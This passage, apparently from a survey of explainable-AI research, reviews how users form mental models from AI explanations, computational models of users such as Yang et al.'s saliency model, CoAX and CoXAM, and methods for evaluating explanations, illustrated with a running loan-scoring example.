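Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, think designers should help users attempt such explanations. The group includes the psychologists Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, and its twelve principles draw heavily on an XAI programme funded by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The first principle is a "Golden Rule": "Explain unto others in such a way as to help them explain to themselves."

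Early in the DARPA programme, researchers assumed that the system would generate an explanation, the user would understand it, and the user's performance would then improve. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding". In their view, users start making sense of a system from the first instruction they get, so an explanation should give them material to test and revise their mental model. Cases where the system fails, or nearly does, are especially useful.

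A lender could follow this advice by letting applicants test changes to their applications. The applicant who concluded from the 0 next to savings that savings don't count could enter savings of 1 and still be refused, then enter 2 and be approved, which would correct the mistake.

Hoffman and colleagues use the same idea to defend counterfactual explanations against the criticism that such explanations do not provide a causal model. They reply that the criticism treats an explanation as finished once the user has received it. A counterfactual also shows users that they can explore the system and how to do so. But they concede that contrasts may help only people who already have some idea of how the system normally behaves, and that some users don't care how a system works and just want to do their job.

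To find out what users have learned, they recommend interviews after the task, with questions such as "Why do you think the AI system did that?" In an earlier review for DARPA, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) see promise in combining interviews with tasks in which people predict the system's decisions. Neither method is enough alone. Someone who thinks the lender looks only at debt could predict many of its refusals correctly, and the mistake would show only when they explained their predictions. An interview without predictions would show what people believe, but not how often those beliefs lead them to predict wrongly.

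This approach does call for a cognitive model of the user. Hoffman and colleagues say an XAI system needs a model of teaching, which needs a cognitive model of how people learn. They admit this may be asking a lot of developers. The cognitive model doesn't have to be quantitative, although some researchers have built quantitative ones.

### Explanations that survive new observations

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, propose a condition for a successful explanation. They begin with the idea, common in cognitive science, that explanations help people generalise and predict. So an explanation of an AI system succeeds if it gives someone a *coherent* mental model, meaning one that does not conflict with further observations of the system's behaviour. If a conflict turns up, the person revises the model and continues.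 The explanation is good enough once a sufficiently thorough search finds no more conflicts. They say society or regulators should decide how thorough the search must be.

The explanation does not have to be faithful. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct, and they repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's point that complete faithfulness is probably unattainable. Faithfulness is useful because it contributes to coherence, but coherence can have other sources.

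If the letter blames the refusal on two changes of job, the applicant's mental model will fit the evidence until they hear of somebody who changed jobs twice and got a loan. The test can therefore expose a plausible falsehood, given enough cases. But most applicants see only one decision, and nearly any story is coherent with one decision. No number of cases could distinguish the lender's two programs, so an engineer needs more than coherence, though it may be all that an applicant needs.

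The second part of the argument, from Jacovi and colleagues, is that people's mental models of AI systems consist of the same *folk concepts* they use to understand human behaviour. In 1944, Heider and Simmel found that people attributed human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes. Technical training does not seem to prevent this. Ehsan and colleagues found that computer science students studying AI also attributed human-like mental powers to AI systems on the basis of explanations, and did so more when the explanations were in ordinary language.

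Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the concepts with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera causes the software to misidentify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. The car drives at 50, hits a bump that the system had not detected, and leaves the road. An observer would distinguish between:

- the *internal representation*, which is how the system represents the world (the limit is 50);
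- the *representation causes*, which are the things that produced this representation (the sign, the camera and the debris);
- the *external causes*, which affected the outcome but not the representation (the bump).

The system would have represented the limit differently if the debris hadn't been there. It would still have got the limit wrong without the bump, but there would have been no crash.

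If an explanation omits any of these parts, people may guess at what is missing. Someone who hears only that the car was doing 50 in a 20 zone might conclude that its software ignores speed limits. Jacovi and colleagues report that every XAI method they examined leaves out at least one part.

Filling the gap for people can also mislead them. The lender might tell the applicant, "The system worked out how far your income exceeded your debt, and it wasn't far enough." That is easy to follow, but it accurately describes only one of the lender's two programs, the one that subtracts debt from income. Somebody needs a cognitive model of the system to know whether an explanation in everyday terms is accurate.

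### Should AI explain the way people do?

Even if people do explain things in the ways Miller describes, AI systems shouldn't necessarily do the same. People may prefer a simple explanation to a true one. Suppose an applicant with income 3, debt 3 and no savings scores 6 − 9 + 0 = −3 and is refused. "Your debt was too high" is short and names a single cause. But if the applicant reduces the debt to 2, the score is 0 and the lender refuses again. Raising income to 4 instead gives −1. Making both changes gives 2, and the lender approves the application. A lender that picked whichever explanation applicants found most satisfying might well mention only the debt.

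The applicant has no savings, which also makes savings easy to overlook as a cause. Neuroscience News reports that the psychologist Vrantsidis, based on a study with Lombrozo, advises people to consider absent or unmentioned causes and to ask whether several factors are at work. For this applicant, savings of 4 would have been enough by themselves.

Another worry is that findings about human action may not apply to machines. In *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens summarise the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory that people regard an action as intentional if the agent wants an outcome, believes the action will bring it about, intends to act, has the skill to do so and is aware of carrying out the intention. People then explain the action by the agent's reasons. The lender's formula has no wants or beliefs, so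 this kind of explanation may not apply to it. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's related distinction between two meanings of "why", which are "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them that way. A trained network is somewhere in between, since a company builds it for a purpose but does not choose its weights one by one.

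Explaining such a system by its "reasons" may lead users to expect it to make human mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues mention AI systems that confuse a turtle with a rifle, and warn that people's reliance on a system can collapse after an error no human would make.

Supporters of the psychological account can reply that people will think this way whatever designers do. Wong and colleagues point out that a theory like Malle's succeeds if it matches how people explain behaviour, so it could be useful to designers even if it were wrong about how minds work. Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with the tendency to see AI systems as human-like. Designers can adapt the system to this tendency, tell people accurately what the system can do, or try to remove the impression of a mind altogether, as we do when we explain how planes fly. The third option means deliberately avoiding the kind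 of explanation we would give for a person's behaviour, and a designer would be unlikely to think of it without knowing about the tendency.

Lombrozo's fourth experiment supports this reply. In the case it used, the two diseases together were one and a half times as likely as the single one, but 61% of participants had earlier chosen the single disease. When she told some new participants how many aliens had both diseases, so that they didn't have to work it out, the figure fell to 17%. She asked others for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, and 46% still chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. In this experiment, giving people the missing number helped much more than asking them to think about likelihood.

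There is a good case for studying how people explain, but a weaker one for copying it. Miller claims only that human explanation is a good place to start. Lombrozo had set the frequencies of the diseases herself, so she could tell that her participants were choosing the less likely explanation. A designer who wants to stop applicants from settling on one cause likewise has to know how many causes the refusal had, and can't learn that from psychology.

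## Computational models of the person reading the explanation

A few research groups have built cognitive models of the user, trying to make the psychological account precise enough to predict, for example, how many loan applicants will misread a particular letter. A lender cannot predict that just from knowing that people favour explanations with few causes.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) presents a computational model of how people interpret saliency maps. The model assumes that users expect an AI system to make the same judgments they would, and that they interpret its saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn.

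### Toaster or quill?

In the experiment, a participant might see a photograph and have to predict whether an image classifier labelled it "toaster" or "quill". This is forward simulation with two possible answers. Suppose that people who see no explanation give "toaster" a probability of 0.70 and "quill" 0.30. These starting beliefs are the *prior*.

The participant then sees a saliency map. According to the theory, the map will shift them towards quill if it looks more like what they would have highlighted for "quill" than what they would have highlighted for "toaster". Yang and colleagues measure this similarity on a scale from 0, when two maps have no highlighted pixels in common, to 1, when they highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. They then convert it into a *likelihood*, which stands for how probable it is that the person would have given this map as their own explanation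 of the label:

likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, under which people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. λ sets how steeply it falls, and is the only number in the model that the researchers have to fit to people's answers.

Say the similarity is 0.2 for toaster and 0.6 for quill, and λ is 5. The likelihood is 5 × exp(−4) ≈ 0.092 for toaster and 5 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.677 for quill. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior for that label, then divides by the total so that the two beliefs add up to 1:

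belief in quill = (0.30 × 0.677) / (0.30 × 0.677 + 0.70 × 0.092) ≈ 0.76

So the map raises the belief from 0.30 to 0.76. With λ at 1, the belief would have risen only to 0.39, and with λ at 10, to 0.96.

The calculation is the same whether or not the map is faithful. If the classifier had chosen "toaster", the model would still predict that most people say "quill" after seeing this map. A designer could therefore detect a misleading explanation by running the classifier and comparing its answer with the model's prediction.

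### Eighty-nine photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the model using 89 photographs and a standard image network that had misclassified 59 of them. Participants chose between the correct label and one other. If the network had misclassified the photograph, the other label was the network's answer. Otherwise, it was the label the network most often confused with the correct one.

The model needs two kinds of data from people. To measure the prior, the researchers asked 41 participants to predict the network's answers without an explanation. To find out what people would have highlighted, they asked separate groups to draw round the important regions, 65 people for the correct labels and 72 for the alternatives, and averaged the drawings for each image and label. The model then had to match the predictions that 46 participants made about the network's answers when shown the saliency maps.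 For each image, the researchers set λ using the other 88 images.

Participants without an explanation correctly predicted the network's answer for 86% of the images it had got right, but 33% of those it had got wrong. With the saliency maps, these figures were 83% and 47%. Yang and colleagues call this measure *fidelity*. It concerns a person's predictions about the AI, so it differs from the faithfulness of an explanation.

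The maps made people better at telling the network's mistakes from its correct classifications, not just more suspicious overall. Without the maps, participants expected a mistake on 14% of the images the network had classified correctly and 33% of those it had misclassified, a gap of 19 percentage points. With the maps, the gap was 30 points. But even then, people predicted the network's mistakes slightly less well than they would have by tossing a coin. On 33 of the 89 images, fidelity was lower with the map than without it.

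The model reproduced this pattern without information about which images the network had misclassified. It predicted that maps would raise fidelity by 12 points when the network was wrong, and the observed rise was 14 points.

### How much the prior explains

The most impressive number in the results is a correlation of 0.86 between the fidelity the model predicted for each image and the participants' fidelity. The results supported all six hypotheses that Yang and colleagues had preregistered, or published before collecting the data, but the correlation was not one of them. It is also hard to interpret, because the model starts with other people's answers about the same images. An image that obviously looks like a toaster, for example, will get mostly "toaster" answers with or without a map.

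Yang and colleagues do not report how well the prior alone does on this measure, but the averages and spreads they report imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 (an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation like theirs). Most of the 0.86 therefore seems to come from knowing what people think before they see any explanation.

In one of the preregistered tests, comparing the maps reduced the squared error by about two-fifths. Explanations changed fidelity by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the squared error of the prior alone must have been about 0.08² + 0.17² ≈ 0.035. The full model's error was 0.014 lower. Some of the remaining error must be chance, since only about 40 people in each group judged each image. So the model captures a good part of what explanations change, which is what matters to a designer.

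Other comparisons support the psychological details of the model. It did slightly worse when the researchers compared the maps pixel by pixel instead of by how much their highlighted regions overlapped. It was no better than the prior alone when they changed the formula so that greater similarity did not always make a label more believable.

### Projecting one's own beliefs

Yang and colleagues interpret the prior as *belief projection*, the assumption that an AI system sees things as we do. Their control participants expected the network to be right 73% of the time on images that people find easy. That fits belief projection, but it also fits a general belief that AI systems are usually right.

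An earlier experiment helps to separate belief projection from a general belief in the AI's accuracy. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), seven raters judged how familiar they were with each pair of categories. Someone who knows little about dogs may struggle to tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. If they project their own beliefs onto the AI, they should be more willing to expect a mistake from it there than on a barn and a flagpole. A general belief in the AI's accuracy would not explain this difference. Participants did better on the AI's correct answers than on its mistakes, and this gap was larger for familiar categories, as expected if they were projecting their own beliefs.

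The explanations in this experiment consisted of saliency maps and example photographs. The researchers chose the photographs by "Bayesian teaching", simulating a learner and picking the examples most likely to lead it to the right conclusion about the AI. The explanations raised the share of the AI's mistakes that people predicted from 33% to 44%, but lowered the share of its correct answers that people predicted from 85% to 79%. Overall fidelity rose from 50% to 55%. The simulated learner was a neural network, and its predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers. This is one reason the 2022 paper replaced it with a model based on psychology. Another is that Yang, Folke and Shafto did not want to use one black box to explain another.

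People seem to make a similar assumption about language models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when told to act on behalf of a human user. The researchers compared the average prediction with the average choices of GPT-4o and of people, and found that participants overestimated how similar GPT-4o's choices were to people's. Because the comparison was with people in general, it does not establish that participants were projecting their own preferences.

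A loan applicant who projects their beliefs onto a lender's system may assume that it weighs debt and savings as they would. If the explanation fits that assumption, they have no reason to revise it. The most useful explanation for them may highlight something they would not have considered.

### Remembering earlier cases

In Yang and colleagues' model, people learn nothing from one image to the next, but real users see a system make many decisions. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) proposes a model with two kinds of learning. In one, feedback gradually tunes the user's existing mental model. In the other, the user deliberately tests hypotheses and may rebuild the mental model altogether. After a series of refusals, for example, a bank employee might tune their mental model by giving debt more weight. They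 might rebuild it if they realised that savings count, after years of assuming that they don't. The paper is a conference abstract and contains no experimental results.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, modelled users as having memories and tested the model on several hundred people. They began by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting the decisions of AI systems that classified wines, people's incomes or types of forest from five attributes. Some students saw feature attributions, which could be positive or negative. Others saw "importance" scores, which leave out everything that counts against the AI's answer. For the refused loan applicant, attributions of +8 for income and −9 for debt would become importance scores of 0 and 9, so the applicant could not tell that their income had helped.

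Students with attributions all ended up adding up the scores, or at least the biggest ones, to see which side had the higher total. Students with importance scores were less consistent. Some tried to remember which way each attribute usually pushed the AI's prediction, then added up the scores using those directions. Some looked at the most important attributes and tried to recall earlier cases with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the wine's actual alcohol content or acidity. Others gave up on the explanation and concentrated on a couple of attributes they thought mattered in general, as students with no explanation did.

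Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a small program. Those that rely on earlier cases use a theory of memory in which similar and recent cases have the most influence:

weight of a remembered case = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since seeing it)

Here *distance* is how much the remembered case differs from the new one, and α is how much differences matter to this person. Suppose α is 10 and a simulated applicant remembers two earlier decisions. The first, a refusal four steps ago at a distance of 0.1, gets a weight of exp(−1) / √4 ≈ 0.18. The second, an approval one step ago at a distance of 0.2, gets a weight of exp(−2) / √1 ≈ 0.14. The applicant would predict a refusal with a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or a little under 60%. The program drops cases that are too old.

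Someone who can see the attributions doesn't need memory. The program adds up the attributions and converts the sum into the probability that the person predicts a refusal, using a parameter for how sensitive the person is to the sum. The refused applicant's attributions sum to −1, so with the parameter set to 1, the simulated person predicts a refusal 73% of the time. The simulated person makes fewer mistakes about applicants whose sums are further from zero.

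### Adding up the bars

Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online. Each saw ten training cases per session with the AI's answers, followed by test cases, some with explanations and some without. People predicted the AI's answers most accurately when they could see attributions, reaching 95% in the forest task. When the researchers took the attributions away, the same people's accuracy fell to 57%, compared with 58% for people who had never had an explanation.

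This makes sense given the strategy, because the attributions add up to the AI's score, and a person who can see them can read off the answer without learning anything about forests or the AI. The drop was smaller in the other tasks, from 84% to 67% for wine and from 86% to 80% for incomes. People without any explanation scored 61% and 68% on those tasks. Rawshan and colleagues report that people who trained with explanations generally tended to do better even after losing them. In their detailed tests, however, only one of the six comparisons with the no-explanation groups was statistically significant, the one for importance scores in the wine task.

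The researchers inferred each person's strategy by finding the program that best fitted their 18 answers in a test session. When the explanation showed importance scores, the program that ignores the explanation was the best fit in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the task. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants. The researchers did not ask the online participants how they had reasoned, because there were too many trials. Two strategies can give the same answers, so these percentages are less certain than what the students said aloud.

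Rawshan and colleagues also compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning programs. These learned from the AI's answers in the training cases, and the researchers tuned their settings to each participant's answers. One measure of fit is how much probability a program gave to the answers that people actually chose. CoAX was best on this measure for every type of explanation. A second measure, BIC, also penalises a program for each parameter that researchers can adjust, since a more flexible program will fit almost anything better. Lower values are better:

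| Explanation | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance scores | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Attributions | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

For attributions, CoAX's 25.7 is in bold as the best fit, but nearest neighbours and the neural network both have lower values. The published figures imply that the penalty here was for about five parameters in CoAX and two in each competing model.

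The comparison leaves out a simpler model that always gives both answers a 50% chance. This model has no parameters, and its BIC on 18 answers is 2 × 18 × ln 2 ≈ 25.0, which is better than all three of CoAX's averages. BIC is a severe test with so few answers per person, and this result does not prove that the strategies are wrong. It does mean that the evidence for CoAX as a model of individuals depends on which measure one prefers.

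CoAX looks better as a model of groups. Across the conditions, the average accuracy of simulated participants correlated at 0.99 with that of real ones. Among participants who saw attributions, simulated accuracy was 79% for incomes (86% for real participants), 96% for forests (95%) and 81% for wine (84%). This is a weaker test than predicting the accuracy of new people, because the researchers gave the simulated participants the mix of strategies and parameters they had inferred from the real ones.

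### Rules or weights?

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion project, studied global explanations, which cover all of a system's decisions. It compared a list of weights, like the 2, −3 and 1 in the lender's formula, with a decision tree. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about which helps people more. To settle this, the researchers built CoXAM, a model that can use either kind of explanation and chooses among seven strategies they identified from sessions with 24 students.

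Three of the strategies are for forward simulation. People shown weights may roughly multiply each value by its weight and add the results, or they may go by a general impression, such as "debt is high, and debt counts against you a lot". People shown a decision tree follow its branches.

The other four are for counterfactual simulation in its original form, where people must find a change that would alter the AI's answer. With weights, people can work backwards from the score. The refused applicant's score is −1 and the weight on debt is −3, so reducing debt by slightly more than a third would be enough. CoXAM assumes that people are more likely to change an attribute with a large weight. In the lender example, it would choose debt half the time, income a third of the time and savings a sixth of the time. People can also work backwards from a general impression of the weights. With a tree,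 they can move one value across a threshold. Finally, some students repeated a change they had made before, which is quick but often fails.

CoXAM treats a prediction as a competition between attributes. For rough arithmetic, it calculates the strength of the evidence by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts. The refused applicant's +8 and −9 almost cancel out, so the strength is only 1/17 ≈ 0.06. For an applicant with income 4, no debt and no savings, it would be 8/8 = 1. The simulated person takes longer over the first case and is more likely to get it wrong.

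CoXAM picks a strategy by weighing up accuracy and time:

value = expected accuracy − (cost per second × expected time)

Suppose going by impressions is right 75% of the time and takes 11.1 seconds, while following a tree is right 72% and takes 9.1 seconds. If each second subtracts 0.02 from a strategy's value, the values are 0.75 − 0.222 = 0.528 for impressions and 0.72 − 0.182 = 0.538 for the tree. The simulated person chooses the tree, although it is less accurate. The times are CoXAM's estimates for the wine task, while the accuracies and the penalty per second are made up for illustration. A small neural network learns by trial and error which strategies have the highest value.

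Rawshan and colleagues tested CoXAM on 340 people recruited online, who predicted an AI's judgements about the quality of wines or the edibility of mushrooms. The judgements were labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Neither decision trees nor weights were the better explanation overall. With the explanation visible, people judging mushrooms were right 79% of the time with a tree and 66% with weights. For wine, people did better with weights once the explanation was hidden, with 72% correct against 64% for a tree. Weights also made it easier to find a change that would alter the AI's answer about a wine, but people still succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 27% with a tree.

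Memory explains part of this in CoXAM. Following a tree from memory means recalling an attribute, its threshold and the next branch at each step, and one lapse can spoil the whole sequence, whereas someone who forgets one weight can still use the others. Real participants with trees dropped from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wine when they could no longer see the explanation. Those with weights showed no significant drop. The tasks also mattered. The relationships between attributes and answers were more nonlinear for mushrooms, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

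### Testing the choice of strategies

For forward simulation, the accuracy of CoXAM's simulated groups correlated at 0.91 with that of real groups, and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. Unlike CoAX, CoXAM also predicts better than a coin flip. Its average BICs run from 48.8 to 54.1 (lower is better), while a program that always gives 50% would have a BIC of about 55.5 over 40 predictions. But for people with the mushroom tree, a rival model that assumes they follow the tree with occasional random errors did better, with a BIC of 47.1 against CoXAM's 52.5. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception and attribute it to CoXAM's larger number of parameters.

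CoXAM was less accurate about counterfactual simulation, where the correlation between groups was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. The researchers tested its predictions of which attribute a person would change against a baseline that assumes people choose attributes according to their importance to the AI. CoXAM had a lower BIC in all six groups, but its published BIC values omit the penalty for its three fitted parameters. Adding the standard penalty, about 11 points, would put the baseline ahead in four of the groups. One of those parameters governs how far people move a value once they have picked an attribute, and if it is not counted, CoXAM keeps a narrow lead in all six groups.

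The strategies that CoXAM infers could still be useful to a designer. For example, it estimates that people with a decision tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials, even though this was the least accurate strategy. If that is right, giving those people a more faithful tree would help little, and it might be better to show them when their usual change doesn't work. A designer could not learn this from a model that only reproduced the percentage of correct answers.

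### Who the models describe

All three models support the psychological account's claim that people misread explanations in systematic ways, and they also predict how often this happens. But their measure of understanding is whether people can predict or change an AI's answers, which is the functional criterion's standard. A person could meet this standard perfectly without knowing which of the lender's two programs was running.

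Building such a model takes a lot of human data. To predict the answers of 46 people, Yang and colleagues used data from 178 others, who had judged or drawn on the same photographs. They say that the need for human drawings limits how widely people can use the model, and that predicting image labels is somewhat removed from real uses of XAI such as auditing and debugging. They think the approach could extend to text and tables, but say further experiments would have to confirm this. Other researchers simulate users with programs that have no psychological content, which can require fewer resources but does not explain why a person went wrong.

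The people in these studies are also a narrow group. Rawshan and colleagues describe CoAX's strategies as a partial set, taken from students and tested on online workers, and say that marginalised groups are underrepresented. Experts and people with something at stake might reason differently. To ensure participants understood the explanations, the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test, which removed 165 of the 500 recruited for CoAX and 300 of the 640 for CoXAM. That is reasonable for studying how people reason with an explanation they can read, but a lender also has to write to applicants who would have failed the test.

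Rawshan and colleagues have used CoAX to simulate experiments that they have not run on people. In one, as the number of attributes increased from one to nine, the simulated participants became less accurate when they had no explanation but more accurate when they could see attributions. The researchers present such results as hypotheses and state in both papers that studies with real users are still needed to confirm them. They also warn that optimising explanations for these prediction tasks alone could lead designers to neglect other goals, such as whether users trust the system appropriately.

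## The case for judging explanations by prediction and use

The researchers who built models of users put a lot of psychology into them but measured understanding by whether people could predict or change an AI system's answers. Supporters of a functional criterion think an explanation only has to help people do things like this. If it helps a bank employee spot wrongly entered data, it doesn't matter whether its designer had a theory of how employees think. Cognitive models of the system or the user may be a good source of ideas for explanations, but on this view they are not evidence that an explanation works.

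Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a reason for focusing on use. They point out that some AI systems, such as software that sorts letters by postcode, need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the system works. People need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, an engineer might build a program that chooses treatments to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them. An explanation can reveal such an omission, and researchers can test whether it does.

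### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of test, which differ in how close they are to real use.

In "application-grounded" tests, people do the job the explanation is meant to help with. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers count the errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such tests to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, which is a demanding standard. These experiments give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of experts' time.

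"Human-grounded" tests replace the real job with a simpler task that laypeople can do, such as forward or counterfactual simulation. Some tests instead ask people which of two explanations is better, but this measures how plausible the explanations seem rather than what people can do with them.

"Functionally-grounded" tests involve no people and instead use a formal property, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Despite the name, such a test may not meet a functional criterion, because we can't infer what a person can do with a tree from its number of branches unless earlier experiments have shown that people can follow smaller trees more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think these tests are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the property, although they also accept them when a method is immature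 or human experiments would be unethical.

To connect the three kinds, they imagine a huge table with a row for each real task, a column for each XAI method, and entries showing how well each method performs on each task. Patterns in the table could reveal which tasks call for similar explanations. Filling it in would be expensive, since every entry requires an experiment in a real application.

### Deleting features

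The most common way to test faithfulness without people is to delete features. Researchers rank the features by their attribution scores and remove the highest-ranked one, for example by greying out a patch of a photograph or replacing a number with its average. They run the system again, record how much the output changes, and repeat with the next feature. If the ranking is good, the output should change more than when they remove features at random.

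For the refused applicant, the attributions were +8 for income, −9 for debt and 0 for savings. Setting debt to zero raises the score from −1 to 8, as its attribution implies. But this match is guaranteed, because the attributions were also calculated against a baseline of zero. Attributions based on the other baseline (income 5, debt 2 and savings 1) also pass if "deleting" a feature means replacing it with its value in that baseline. So the test can't show which baseline to use.

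Deleting features also creates unnatural inputs. Suppose a network becomes less confident that a photograph shows a dog when researchers black out the head. The network may have relied on the head, or it may be reacting to the black rectangle, which didn't appear in its training data. One remedy, "remove and retrain", is to delete the same features from the training data and train a new network on the result. But the new network isn't the one the researchers wanted to explain, and it may have learned to rely on other features.

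Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that different measures of faithfulness rank XAI methods differently. A developer can therefore make a method look good by choosing a measure that favors it.

### Answers hidden in explanations

In forward simulation, researchers can measure the value of an explanation by the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

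Judging explanations by prediction is difficult because an explanation can reveal the answer. "Your debt was too high" doesn't state the lender's decision, but anyone who reads it will guess that the lender refused. Attributions can also reveal the answer, because people can add them up, as the students in the CoAX study did.

To correct for leakage, researchers can check which explanations let someone guess the output without seeing the input. They can then calculate the average gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and average the two results. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 make no difference. The ordinary average gain is 27 points, and the corrected average is 15.

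An explanation can leak the system's answer and still be good. An honest account of why the lender refused will usually imply that it refused. But if people can read the answer off the explanation, the test doesn't show whether they learned anything else. Researchers can learn more by hiding the explanation before the test, or by asking people what the system would do with a changed input.

### Programs as students and users

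Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by training a "student" program to imitate the AI system. During training, the student gets inputs, the system's outputs and explanations of those outputs. In the test, it gets new inputs without explanations. The explanations are as good as the improvement in how well this student predicts the system, compared with a student trained without them.

The lender example shows why this can work. A student learns very little about the lender's weights from seeing it refuse an applicant with income 4 and debt 3. If the student also gets the attributions, 8 for income and −9 for debt, it can divide each by its input to find that the weights are 2 and −3. It needs an applicant with some savings to find the last weight, the one on savings.

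Few loan applicants would do that division. A program can extract information that people would never notice in an explanation, and could in principle learn even from a code that means nothing to people. A good score therefore shows that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person would find it.

Chen and colleagues use simulated users to help plan experiments with people. They train a program on the information a participant would see, along with the correct answers to some practical question, such as whether the AI system has a particular fault, and then test it on new cases. If the program can't answer the question, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and an experiment with people may not be worth running. People could still succeed where the program fails, because they have knowledge of the world that the program lacks.

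Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for participants. A language model can process the same instructions and explanations as a person and answer in words, without being trained for the task. Its general knowledge makes it more like a human participant but complicates the test. A model that has already learned which wines experts prefer may predict a wine classifier's answers without using the explanation. Researchers can measure the effect of this prior knowledge by also running the test without explanations. This comparison won't show whether the model processes explanations as people do, since it may go through all of a long table that most people would skim. Only experiments with people can settle whether scores from any of these programs match what people learn.

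### A useful feature with no information about the target

Haufe and colleagues think that researchers should define mathematically what a correct explanation would be, for a particular purpose, before they measure whether a method provides one, and that most such tests skip this step. They support this with examples in which the right answer is known. The following example is one of theirs, with a sign changed.

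A model has to work out a quantity z from two features. Feature 1 is z + d, where d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with z. Feature 2 is d. The perfect model subtracts one from the other:

output = feature 1 − feature 2 = (z + d) − d = z

If z is 3 and d is 2, the features are 5 and 2, and the output is 3. If d is 7 instead, the features are 10 and 7, and the output is still 3. Feature 2 has a weight of −1, the same size as the weight on feature 1. But feature 2 by itself doesn't help predict the target, because z and d are independent.

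Features like this are called *suppressor variables*. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to identify unusual blood pressure.

The weight of −1 is correct, but people may want to know several things about feature 2:

| Question about feature 2 | Answer | Can we tell from its weight? |
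|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output if feature 2 rises by 1 and feature 1 stays the same? | It falls by 1 | Yes |
| What happens to the output if the disturbance d rises by 1? | Nothing, because both features rise | No |
| Is feature 2 related to the target? | No | No |
| Would changing feature 2 in the real world change the target? | No | No |

A hiring program might use applicants' sex to remove a distortion from another feature, which would make its output less dependent on sex. A regulator who finds that the program gives weight to sex may still conclude that it discriminates. Similarly, a doctor might reject a good model because its explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease.

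The deletion test doesn't help here. Suppose z and d are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model classifies whether z is positive. With both features, it is always right. If we replace feature 2 with its average, 0, the output becomes z + d. This has the right sign when z and d are equal, but it is 0 when they differ, so the classification is then random and overall accuracy falls to 75%. Feature 2 is therefore important by this test. Retraining doesn't change the result, because no model can do better than 75% with feature 1 alone.

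Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should assign importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, do not guarantee this. Pattern, a method that relates the model's output to each feature separately, does so in these examples. In our example, the output is z, which is unrelated to d, so Pattern gives feature 2 a score of zero.

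But this score would mislead an engineer who wanted to save money by no longer measuring unimportant features, because dropping feature 2 would ruin a perfect model. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of correctness, and that no single explanation will serve a regulator, a doctor and an engineer. Their example gives us more reason to avoid reading attributions as facts about the world than to reject attributions themselves.

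It is unclear how much harm suppressors do in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to dismiss suppressors in artificial data designed to include them, but it also says that their effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### Explanations as means to an end

Some philosophers doubt that people should want interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". She argues that terms like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as safety or the absence of discrimination. There may be better ways to achieve those goals. A bank that wants to know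 whether its credit-scoring program treats women and men equally can compare the program's decisions about them and check the training data for bias.

This is a useful challenge to the assumption that opacity is always the problem. It works best when we know what to check. Comparing decisions about women and men won't reveal that the program penalises people born abroad. To find that, someone has to think of comparing them with people born in the country.

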